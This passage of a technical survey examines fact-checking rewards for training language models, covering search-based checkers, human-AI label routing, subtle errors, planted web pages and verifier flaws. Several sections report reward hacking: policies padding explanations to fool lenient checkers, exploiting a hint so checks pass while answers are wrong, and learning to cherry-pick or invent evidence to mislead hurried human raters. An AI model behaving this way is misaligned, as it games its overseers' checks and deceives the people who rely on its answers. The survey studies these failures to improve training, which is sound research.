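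This cut the time for scoring a batch from 1,056 seconds to 127, making scoring about eight times faster. The whole training step fell from 1,141 seconds to 212, a 5.4-fold reduction that the researchers mistakenly attribute to scoring. The preparation took 20 hours on four H100s, and it takes about 78 training steps to save that much elapsed time.

The researchers built separate training data and truth-estimating models for each of their three model sizes, although they describe the prepared material as permanently reusable, even for models of other sizes. New questions need new checklists, and the stored verdicts become outdated as facts change.

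A bigger concern is that the truth-estimating model seems to have learned little from the verdicts. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 83.5% accuracy on a test set of half true and half false claims. The same model before this training, shown a few examples in its prompt, reached 81.0%. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from earlier training. The policy began as the same model, so only the checklist can catch the errors they share.

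The policies nevertheless did well in the Baidu tests. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, training with the new reward raised precision on biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%, while training with FActScore as the reward raised it to 54.8%. For a version already trained on reasoning examples, FActScore gave higher precision (57.6% against 55.7%), but the new reward led to fuller answers on the other tests. Only the new reward gives credit for covering a checklist, so these results don't isolate the effect of searching less.

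### One lookup per sentence

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, go further and replace the judgement with a count. Their method, CorVer, uses a model with only half a billion parameters to pick out the subject and object of each sentence. It then counts how often their main words occur close together in Wikipedia, within a window of 1,000 tokens. The count $c$ determines a small reward for that sentence:

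$$r = \begin{cases} -0.3 & c = 0 \\ -0.1 & 1 \le c \le 4 \\ 0 & 5 \le c \le 19 \\ +0.1 & c \ge 20 \end{cases}$$

A run needs roughly 120,000 of these lookups, each taking milliseconds. In the May 2026 version of the paper, training with CorVer took 3.2 hours on average and was 4.8 to 8.4 times faster than with four methods that use language models or other neural networks as checkers. Those methods ran with fewer answers per question to keep the computation manageable, so the difference in speed per answer is larger. Their smaller number of answers also makes CorVer's better accuracy in most comparisons less impressive.

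The count is only loosely related to truth. In 700 sentences that people labelled, 81% of those with a count of 20 or more, which earn the top reward, were correct. So were 23% of those with a count of zero, which receive the largest penalty. CorVer also doesn't check how the subject and object are related, so "Thomas Vane was the first keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse" and "Thomas Vane burned down the Harrow Point lighthouse" get the same count.

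Fan and colleagues argue that a count has an advantage over a neural checker, which may be unreliable on the same rare subjects as the policy. That is true, but Wikipedia also has little information about rare subjects, so the count will often penalize true statements about them.

Besides the reward based on counts, CorVer gives the policy +2 if its answer matches a stored correct one and −1 if it doesn't, so the method needs questions with known answers. This 3-point difference is ten times the most that the counts usually add. All six models that Fan and colleagues trained improved on all five tests, but comparing them with the untrained models can't show how much of the improvement came from the lookups.

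### When is a dearer check worth buying?

It depends on whether the cheap checker's errors are random. Let $a$ be the share of true answers that a pass-or-fail checker accepts and $f$ the share of false ones. A true answer then earns $a - f$ more than a false one on average. As a rough rule, the number of answers needed to detect this difference through the noise grows with

$$\frac{1}{(a - f)^2}$$

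If the difference is 0.9 for an expensive checker and 0.6 for a cheap one, the cheap one needs about 2.25 times as many answers. When the cheap checker's errors are random, the expensive one is worth buying only if the total cost per answer, including writing the answer, is less than 2.25 times as high.

Extra answers don't help with systematic errors. If the cheap checker always accepts the tourist leaflet's date of 1871, then $a - f$ is zero for that question, however many answers it checks. In such cases, the money should go toward better evidence or a better judge.

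More searches do not always make checking more accurate. In *SAGE*'s tests with GPT-4o as the judge, going from one round of search to three raised agreement with people from 0.74 to 0.91 on a set of ambiguous questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On questions that combine several facts, agreement rose only from 0.64 to 0.70. Zhao and colleagues built a checker that makes one search per claim and looks in Wikipedia first. It agreed with human judges more often than SAFE, which makes five searches per claim, at less than a seventh of the cost. They found that many of SAFE's results were duplicates and suspect that the extra results distracted the model. An extra search seems to be worth paying for when it follows up on what the last one missed.

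A developer could also save by checking only some of the answers. Sampling within a group doesn't suit GRPO well, because an unchecked answer has no score to compare with the others. It is better to drop whole questions that are unlikely to teach the policy anything. If each answer passes with probability $p$, a group of $n$ answers contains both passes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1 - p)^n$$

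If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that four answers include both right and wrong ones is 88% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 19% when $p$ is 0.95. In the second case, all the answers get the same score in about four groups out of five. Those groups produce no advantage, so the money spent on checking them is wasted. Fan and colleagues avoid most of this waste by generating 16 answers to each question and mainly keeping the questions that the model gets right at least once but not every time.

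The most expensive checks are better used to audit the cheap checker than to supply the reward. Suppose five people each research the same 400 claims, chosen at random from those the cheap checker passed. At 25.2 ratings per hour, this takes about 80 hours. If they find 10% of the claims false, the share of false claims among all those the checker passed is probably between 7% and 13%. Auditing single claims can sample from many more answers than auditing whole answers, since the same 80 hours would cover only 20 answers of 20 sentences each. The audit needs to be repeated during training because the policy's errors change as it learns.

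## Do people and an AI checker judge facts better together than alone?

Having people check only the sentences that an AI rater is unsure of saves them time. It might also produce better labels than people or the AI could alone, if they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested this approach on 1,918 sentences from answers by Bard, Google's chatbot now called Gemini, collected in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as correct. They then measured how often an AI rater, ordinary online workers and combinations of the two matched that label.

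### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to imitate fact-checks written by people. Like the earlier checkers, it split each sentence into claims and looked each one up. It then copied out the most relevant quotations, explained what they implied and judged the sentence accurate only if all its claims were.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times, but the researchers discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence, which therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. For example, if 20 of 33 runs call the sentence "The lighthouse at Harrow Point was first lit in 1871" accurate, the confidence is 20/33, or 0.61. People judge sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, including this one, and the AI's verdict is kept for the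 rest.

The rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total:

| Who judges | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences (%) | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3 | 71.3 |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to the people | 91.3 | 84.5 |

If $s$ is the share of sentences that go to people, $h$ is the people's accuracy on those sentences and $a$ is the AI's, then

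$$\text{accuracy}_{routed} = \text{accuracy}_{AI} + s\,(h - a)$$

For unaided people the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points. People are less accurate than the AI overall, but that doesn't affect the gain because the formula includes their accuracy only on the sentences they receive.

People saw only the 280 sentences the AI was unsure of, which included 111 of the roughly 236 it got wrong. The AI was confident about the other 125, so even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

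Those confident errors would do the most harm in a reward because they are systematic. If the tourist leaflet comes first in the search results, nearly all 50 runs will find it and agree on 1871, so the rule will keep the wrong verdict.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact value.

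### What to show the raters

The AI's work could also help the people who judge the doubtful sentences. To find out which parts of it help, Jain and colleagues split their workers into ten separate groups. One group had no help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of single workers on the 280 sentences for five of the groups:

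| What the workers saw | All 280 (%) | AI's verdict right (%) | AI's verdict wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | – | – |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two opposing fact-checks (debate) | 64.9 | – | – |

(The 45% follows by arithmetic from the other figures.)

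Showing workers quoted evidence made their judgments more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, workers who saw these additions did worse than chance, because many of them followed its mistake. The AI was wrong about four in ten of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains.

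One possible reason is that the AI can quote sound evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the AI quotes both the harbour records and the leaflet, then sides with the leaflet. A worker who sees only the quotations has to weigh them and may well prefer the records. If the display also includes the AI's argument for 1871, accepting that argument is less work than weighing the quotations.

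Jain and colleagues also offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and workers who saw the AI's verdict still followed its mistakes, so laziness probably isn't the whole explanation.

In the debate display, workers saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They didn't follow the AI's mistakes, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. This was a weak test of debate, because neither side could reply to the other and the model hadn't been trained to argue for an assigned side. The workers also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and some may have ignored it.

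The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm done by verdicts. Evidence was the only one of nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If no display helped, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one of the nine would appear to help this much. The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict together had a p-value below 0.001.

Two user studies from 2026 support showing people the evidence behind an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported. They worked faster with passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate, and there was some evidence that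 long answers made this worse. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026) overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI's advice was right, but people can find evidence useful without judging any better.

### What practice changes

The 91.3% in the first table comes from an additional run in which all workers saw the evidence. The researchers opened this run to everyone who had taken part before. The 89.3% comes from the first wave of ratings, when the task was newer to the workers, so the two-point gap combines the effects of evidence and practice.

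A third wave of ratings separates the two better. By then, single unaided workers were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. (For majority votes the improvement is unclear, because the paper gives the first-wave figure as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The third-wave figure is 85.8%.) Jain and colleagues had practised workers judge the sentences with and without help, then applied the routing rule to their majority votes:

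| What practised workers saw | Accuracy after routing (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3 |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 88.9 |

Evidence added only 0.2 points to the accuracy of practised workers, and the difference on the doubtful sentences was not significant. Practice therefore probably explains most of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The fullest display lowered the accuracy of individual workers on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, even though it included everything in the evidence display.

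Routing doubtful sentences to workers helped more consistently, beating the AI alone in both waves. A cautious reading is that these workers improved the judgments on those sentences, and that training them was at least as useful as giving them an assistant. A team that builds an assistant should test it again as its raters improve.

### From better labels to a better reward

Jain and colleagues did not train a model on any of these labels, so it is unknown whether making the labels two or three points more accurate would make a trained model more truthful. The published accuracies also count accepted false claims and rejected true claims together, so a method could raise its accuracy while accepting more false claims.

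The workers could read the whole response but judged one sentence at a time. This made reliable labels easier to collect, but small error rates add up over a long answer. If each verdict independently has a 0.913 probability of being right, all 20 verdicts on a 20-sentence answer are right only 16% of the time. For the AI alone, with a probability of 0.877, this falls to 7%. These errors would matter most for an all-or-nothing reward. Judging single sentences also can't show whether the answer leaves out something important.

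The labels treated as correct also came from people, though better-trained ones. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate. If trained raters and ordinary workers miss the same errors, the study counts the AI as wrong when it catches one. The human advantage on doubtful sentences could then come partly from these shared mistakes, especially if those sentences are the hardest to label.

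Expert labels can be poor when the material is difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on subjects in which the specialists had published. The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly. Of the test claims, 120 were false and 23 were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 errors were false claims accepted as true.

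The specialists then re-examined the claims on which an AI agent disagreed with them, after seeing its verdict and reasons. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent in the later rounds. In the first round, the agent alone was right about 73% of the test claims, so the specialists did better with its help than either had done alone. The published breakdown of their decisions, which matches the first round, shows that they accepted the agent's correction four times in five when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer five times in six when they had been right and it was wrong.

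This is a counterexample to the idea that showing verdicts always hurts. The specialists may have found it easier to disagree with the agent because they knew the subject and had committed to an answer before seeing the agent's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that asking for a person's own judgement first could preserve useful corrections. But the specialists also took a second look at difficult claims, which alone may explain some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that took a second look without the agent. The specialists corrected none of the claims that both they and the agent had got wrong in that round.

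### Attempts to repeat the routing gain

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, has since led two larger collaborations that tested routing on other tasks. Neither found a dependable gain.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions from nine sources to online workers and GPT-5-mini. The questions covered facts, reading, reasoning and deception. To test routing, they set the thresholds on one part of the data and measured accuracy on the rest, which avoids the upward bias from the earlier study's choice of threshold. Routing was 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

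One source was the search questions from Google's FACTS suite. GPT-5-mini answered 86.7% of them correctly, while the workers' majority answers were right 69.4% of the time. People did well on questions that a single search could answer, and the AI was better at combining several facts. The workers had to answer the questions themselves, which is harder than judging a given answer, so these results may understate how useful people would be as checkers.

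Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 workers on 3,957 items in eight datasets, two of them factual. The workers' majority answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a router that always chose correctly would have scored

$$65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0\%$$

Routing did worse than using whichever of the two was better, by an average of 0.3 points, even though Shi and colleagues picked the best-performing rule for each set-up after seeing the test results. It was hard to tell in advance who was right, because the models' stated confidence was an unreliable guide. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemini the figure is 68%.

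The DeepMind system may have done better because its AI rater was trained for a single task and gave a fairly reliable measure of confidence, based on dozens of separate searches and verdicts. If so, routing could work for a well-tested fact-checker but might not improve labels in general. Nobody has yet repeated the DeepMind experiment on the same task with a current model, which would probably make fewer errors for people to correct.

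There is still a reason to involve people. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with the workers' (a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model and the workers). A second AI rater is therefore less likely to catch the first one's errors than a group of ordinary people, even if it is equally accurate. This supports the earlier worry that a judge and a policy trained on similar text will share some false beliefs.

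Showing the workers Sonnet's suggestions used up much of this independence. In one arrangement, they saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the workers' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the FACTS questions their overall accuracy fell by 26.3 points. The assistant that wrote the suggestions couldn't search the web, so workers may have accepted guesses from its memory on questions they could have looked up. (The researchers don't treat these comparisons as proof of cause and effect.)

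### Giving the AI rater a search engine

An AI rater can also use search without people. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on pairs of long factual answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write both answers and then put factual errors into one of them. The AI rater had to prefer the other, with or without a version of SAFE as its search tool:

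| GPT-4o's instructions | Correct choice without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick the better answer" | 63 | 81 |
| Detailed instructions, including to write its own answer first | 78 | 80 |

Search improved the choices by 18 points with simple instructions, but by only two with detailed ones. Much of what search added with simple instructions was therefore available from GPT-4o's own memory, once the instructions made it consider the facts. This fits the suspicion that a judge asked for a general preference often rewards style even when it could have noticed an error. A planted error in an answer about a familiar subject may be easy to catch from memory, but search could still be necessary for facts the model doesn't remember, such as the opening date of an obscure lighthouse.

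Non-experts chose correctly 76.8% of the time when they expressed a preference, and they called the two answers equal in 18% of their ratings. The AI rater with search did slightly better. But the raters only had to pick the worse of two answers, while a pass-or-fail reward requires judging whether a single answer contains any error.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies the routing idea to search. In this 2026 framework, an AI judge first gives a verdict from memory. If it is confident, the verdict stands. Otherwise, it searches the web and judges again, and it can decline to give a verdict if it is still unsure. This avoids searches that wouldn't change the result, but it has the same weakness as routing doubtful cases to people, because the judge won't check a wrong answer it is confident about, such as 1871 for the year.

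## Does checking still work when the errors are subtle?

Searching every time would expose some of a judge's confident mistakes, but it would miss other errors. A subtle error is a false or misleading statement that a quick search and a comparison with the results will probably miss. Whether an error is subtle depends partly on the checker. For example, a program that reads only the snippets under Google's links may miss a wrong date that a program that opens the page could catch.

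### Six errors and the steps they escape

The invented lighthouse at Harrow Point can supply an example of each type:

| Error | Example, and the truth | Step it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail in a true story | "Thomas Vane rowed out and saved four sailors in 1883." His daughter did the rowing. | Comparing, because pages about the rescue match nearly every word |
| True claims that together mislead | "The board halved the keeper's pay in 1890. Two ships struck the reef that winter." The light was burning both times. | Splitting, because each sentence is true alone |
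| Omitted qualification | "Sailors could see the light from 20 miles away." This was true only after 1954. | Comparing, because a page does give 20 miles |
| False causal link | "The fog bell fell silent because villagers complained." They did complain, but the bell had cracked. | Splitting, if the checker tests the silence and the complaints but not the "because" |
| Specialist claim that no accessible page settles | "The first lens was two degrees out of true." An engineer's report that nobody has scanned says five. | Searching |
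| Error that the sources share | "The lighthouse was first lit in 1871." Suppose that every website copied the tourist leaflet and the harbour records never went online. | None, because every step works but the evidence is wrong |

Closer reading would catch some of these errors. A checker that opens whole pages could catch the errors about who rowed the boat and when the light reached 20 miles. One that judges the answer as a whole could notice what the sentences about pay and shipwrecks imply, although the Washington group told its whole-answer checker to accept omissions. Closer reading would not correct the lens or the opening date, because the checker has no page with the correct information. VeriScore gives no credit for an unsettled claim like the one about the lens, while the binary reward lets it pass.

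Errors at this level are hard for people too, as the specialists' mistakes in *DeepFact* show.

### What selection leaves behind

Training on a checker's verdicts favours whatever the checker passes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 answers are correct, 20 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. The checker passes all the correct answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle ones. (This is illustrative arithmetic, not a measurement.)

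| Answers | Before checking | Passed | Share of passed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 | 89 |
| Obvious error | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Subtle error | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The checker helps, since the error rate falls from 30% before checking to 11% among the passed answers. But subtle errors now make up 78% of the remaining errors, compared with 33% before. Anyone who reviews the passed answers with another quick search will find few errors and may conclude that few are left.

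The share of answers with a subtle error still fell slightly, from 10% to 9%, but it can rise on harder questions. If 10 answers in 100 are correct, 60 contain an obvious error and 30 contain a subtle one, the same checker passes all 10 correct answers, 6 with obvious errors and 21 with subtle errors. Among the answers that pass, 27% are correct, up from 10%, but 57% contain a subtle error, up from 30%. A user who could have spotted the obvious errors may be worse off.

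The effect of repeated selection depends on why the checker passes 70% of the subtle errors. If each subtle error has a random 70% chance of passing in every round, correct answers eventually replace almost all of them. After ten rounds, subtle errors make up less than 1% of answers in the first example and about 8% in the second. If the checker instead always passes the same 70% of subtle errors, those errors get the same reward as correct answers, and repeated selection will not remove them.

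The problem is worse when the policy doesn't know the truth. Suppose it writes eight answers, seven with obvious errors and one with a subtle error that passes. GRPO gives the passing answer an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone "I don't know" got in the earlier example. Since both pass, the policy may learn whichever it tries more often.

### When accepted errors grow

According to the formula for the ideal policy, accepted errors and correct answers should keep their starting proportions, since both earn a reward of 1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why real training may not preserve these proportions. They analyse a fixed pass-or-fail checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make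 up $p(1-q)$ of all answers, but the reward depends only on $p$. If $p$ rises from 79% to 90% while $q$ rises from 11% to 25%, the reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 70% to 67.5%.

The proportions can shift because every change to the model's weights affects many answers at once. Let the vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ be the average directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more probable. In a simplified version of training with perfectly smooth steps, $q$ grows exactly when

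$$(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{n}) + q\,|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{c}|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if moving from rejected answers towards correct ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose correct answers about lighthouses give exact dates more often than rejected answers do, and accepted errors give them more often still. Learning to give exact dates then favours accepted errors most. The second term is never negative. It increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

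In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the effect of training depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, training improved both the reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. These percentages are specific to the simulation, but the results suggest that a developer should measure how many accepted answers are wrong before training, when errors may still be rare enough for training to help.

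### Why the training record can't reveal them

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no program can find the errors the checker accepted using only the record of prompts, answers and verdicts that developers keep during training. If the checker accepts 1871 as the opening date, it gives the same reward whether or not the date is true, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same record. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

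Although the proof rules out a guarantee, a developer can reasonably suspect a problem if every answer settles into one odd pattern, because she knows something about what true answers look like. To confirm the suspicion, she needs information that the checker didn't have.

An audit can provide that information by checking whether some accepted answers are really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to lower the probability of known errors, and they remove the part of this adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that got those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.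 With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

We can infer little about web checking from the size of this collapse, because the hint gave the model an easy way to cheat on every prompt, whereas no single trick produces a false but well-supported claim about every subject. The theory also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, which the audit of VeriScore contradicts. A program could audit the digits perfectly, while a person auditing a claim about a lighthouse might rely on the same websites as the checker. The argument about the record still applies to web checking, because it requires only that the checker's verdict be the same whether the claim is true or false.

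### Lenient checkers and noisy ones

Some checker errors are more dangerous than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several checkers on a task where a computer can calculate the correct answer. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved, the user's role and past violations. The model must explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can identify those features exactly and score the explanation from 0 to 1.

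The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 150 steps with the exact score or with one of several flawed versions of it. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where they trained twice, the table gives both results:

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Credit if the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
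| Credit for relevant features, no penalty for others | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
| One rule missing from the checker | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

The second and third rows describe lenient checkers, which tend to score explanations above their true value. In the first run with the second row's reward, the checker's final score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, for example by naming eight features when three determined the outcome.

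Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models learn to exploit lenient checkers, while random errors only weaken the training signal. For the same amount of misranking, they estimate that lenient checkers do about 2.3 times as much damage as noisy ones, though the interval runs from 1.7 to 7.3. But the table shows that a noisy checker can harm the policy just as much. With ten features per explanation, errors on 15% of single features affect about 80% of explanations. A web checker that wrongly rejects many supported claims shouldn't count as safe just because it is strict.

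Earlier studies also disagree about how much error a reward can contain before it harms training. As Arunkumar and colleagues report, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found random errors of up to 15% harmless when the reward depended only on the final result. Egashira and colleagues (2026) made a checker's errors systematic on arithmetic problems and found that the effects on training ranged from delay to collapse. The overall error rate didn't predict which effect occurred.

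When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the reward in the second row did harm in all ten runs, and the harm was clear in seven. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. None of the runs involved searching or written sources, so the numbers don't transfer to web checking. The finding that a missing rule did no harm is only partly reassuring, because a checker with one outdated page will also rank most answers correctly, but not the answers that depend on that page.

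Their method of testing a checker before training transfers better to web checking. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The lenient checker in the second row did so 21% of the time. For web checking, a developer could write pairs of answers that differ only in one of the six errors above. A checker that ignores omitted qualifications would do no better than chance on the pairs that test for them, whatever its average accuracy.

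### How much does a stronger checker help?

The most obvious remedy is a better checker. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question came with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. A language model marked which points an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of points met. The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers, but their marks were not used in training.

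At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the points for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and counted how many of them all three reference models rejected:

| Grader and subject | Newly credited points that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39% at first, 65% later |
| Weak, science | 63% at first, 75% later |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

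The strong grader was far better, and its errors didn't grow as the policy learned. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving. This is good evidence that using a stronger grader can prevent much of the damage.

In the remaining errors, both graders gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Each type made up roughly a third of the cases. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors but in nearly the same proportions, so the strong grader seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. The same mistakes would let a web checker accept the story of Vane and the rowing boat.

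A strong grader can also correctly apply a rubric that rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with the strong grader, three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% depended on verifying that a statement was true or on leaving something out.

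A web checker tests whether claims are true, so it shouldn't lose accuracy in quite this way. But it also checks mostly what an answer contains, and it has no list of the qualifications the answer should include. The graders in this study didn't look anything up, the three reference models can be wrong, and the researchers trained only once in each setting. The percentages therefore aren't error rates for web checkers, though the benefit of a stronger grader is large enough that it probably carries over.

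### Persuading a rater in a hurry

Human raters can also be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama-2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They rewarded it using models of human preference. Afterwards, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the story in front of them. In a second experiment, students had ten minutes to judge computer programs.

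Training made people more likely to approve the model's answers but hardly made the answers more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers to questions about stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on judgements of arguments for such answers, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general preferences. The rate at which they accepted incorrect programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to give arguments with subtle causal fallacies. Its programs passed the simple tests that people tended to write but failed on harder inputs.

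Later work casts doubt on how typical the training was. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The policy received only the opening, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

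Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward no longer climbed at the expense of correctness. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward hacking didn't come back. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the accuracy gain, while the new model or prompts seem to explain why the hacking stopped.

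They didn't repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the other reward model. In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They also say that cutting texts short is common in practice.

The dispute is mostly about whether the set-up was realistic, and both sides' results are useful for web checking. A policy trained against a judge without the source learned arguments that also fooled people who had the source but only three minutes to use it. Answers became much better when the judge had the source and the policy had enough information to be right. This supports checking against evidence, but it is less reassuring about subtle errors, because the source was a story that contained everything needed to settle each question, and the web often doesn't.

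### When the pages are wrong

A checker can also work well and still find a page with wrong information. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a search for California's minimum wage finds a 2021 article that lists $14 an hour. Limiting the search to the past year brings up a 2025 government page that lists $16. The old article was accurate when it appeared, so checking only the source's reputation wouldn't have caught the error.

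Dai and colleagues trained a model to restrict its searches by date or website, which raised its use of such restrictions from 10% of cases to 75%. On six sets of questions, its answers were right only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points more often than those of the strongest comparable web-searching model. The model was also learning to answer questions using stored correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a checker would benefit.

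No single search restriction suits every claim. Limiting results to the past year helps when checking wages, but it would hurt when checking Harrow Point by favouring recent travel pages over old records. Restricting a search to official websites can return no results, as in one of the paper's examples, a search for the Eiffel Tower on Chinese government sites.

Planted pages are harder to deal with because someone has designed them to look reliable. Suppose a hotel owner publishes nine websites that all give the same false date, 1871. A checker that counts agreeing pages would accept the date. To avoid this, it would have to trace the claim to its origin and count all nine pages as one source. Training can also spread the error further, because a policy rewarded for repeating the claim may go on repeating it to users who never see the pages.

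Storing the pages before training lets developers inspect them and prevents anyone from adding new ones partway through. But a false page in the store stays there for the whole run, and every answer that agrees with it earns the reward.

### Critics and debate

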